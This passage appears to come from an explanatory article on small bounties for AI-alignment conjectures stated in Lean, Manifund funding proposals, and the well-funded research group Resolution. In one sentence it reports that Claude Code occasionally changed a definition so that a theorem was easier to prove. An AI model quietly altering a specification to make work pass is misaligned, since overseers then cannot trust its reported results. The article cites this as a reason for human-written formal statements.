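To separate these explanations, someone would need to compare similar conjectures, some with a bounty and some without, or some stated in Lean and some in prose. The two conjectures here are too different for that, because one was true and very hard to prove and the other was false. We can therefore infer little about how the bounties were run from the difference in how readers did.

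The money itself probably had little effect. In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, a mathematician with some Lean experience asked for at least $3,500 a month for similar work, including $200 for AI systems. At that rate, $500 pays for about three working days. Gillen and Harwood spent longer than that just finding and confirming the error.

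The bounty was small, but it may have contributed to the final result, most clearly by attracting Gillen and Harwood to the problem. They had planned to try for it, and without it they might have chosen a different part of the theory. Wentworth and Lorell could then have gone on relying on the false proof for much longer, although the bounty didn't reward finding the error in it.

AI systems may also have reduced the motivation needed to attempt the conjecture. In 2025, trying to prove it meant giving up evenings or weekends, but in 2026 someone could leave a model working on it in the background, at little extra cost if they already paid for a subscription. More people will attempt a problem when it takes less effort, but someone then has to sort through the results. Lean makes this manageable for proofs, so a formal statement is more valuable now than when only people were likely to read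 it.

### Was it the right problem?

Wentworth and Lorell had expected to build nearly all their later work on the first conjecture. But the contributor who doubted its importance had some reason to, since the translation theorem does not depend on it.

More generally, bounties may draw effort towards questions that are already precise. According to the Manifund proposal, alignment theory currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than it needs proofs. For example, researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe but don't have a good mathematical definition of "safe". Resolution similarly suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

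The second conjecture has now reached that stage. Someone has to find a replacement for the original statement, and Lean can't check whether a proposed replacement is useful, so Wentworth and Lorell would have to judge that themselves.

Resolution's founders consider even a "pseudo-proof" worth hundreds of experiments. Wentworth and Lorell dismissed numerical violations in 2025, which is a reason not to take that too literally. For most of Resolution's work, the founders recommend using theory and experiments together, because each can expose false progress that the other misses. Gillen and Harwood found the error in a similar way.

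### Other ways to pay for such work

The Manifund proposal includes a programme of formal bounties. A person would write each theorem's statement in Lean without AI help, along with small lemmas to test that the definitions behave as intended. Anyone could then submit a proof, and the organizers would pay if comparator, the tool used on Lorell's theorem, confirmed that the proof matched the statement. The proposed topics include Wentworth's work and older ideas such as quantilizers, agents that limit how hard they optimize.

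This arrangement would have avoided two problems with the first bounty. A proof with a hidden gap couldn't have closed it, and the statement would have had to specify the largest acceptable constant in advance. The proposer had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, which was one reason for wanting humans to write the statements. They also suggested testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formalizations. The proposal asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 and had received no bids.

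Resolution pays researchers to work on such problems full time. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June 2026 under its original name, Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. They want stronger reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. They plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, in case most of them fail. One of their interests is agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that natural latents belong to.

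The founders hoped to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first, much of it for running AI systems. They have since secured $160 million from a philanthropic funder, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The first bounty, by comparison, was $500.

Resolution's approach could cover work that a bounty can't easily reward, such as looking for better definitions or checking other people's proofs. But its founders don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentorship, and they worry this could reduce opportunities for newer researchers. Gillen and Harwood found the error during a project they had started for practice with the proofs.
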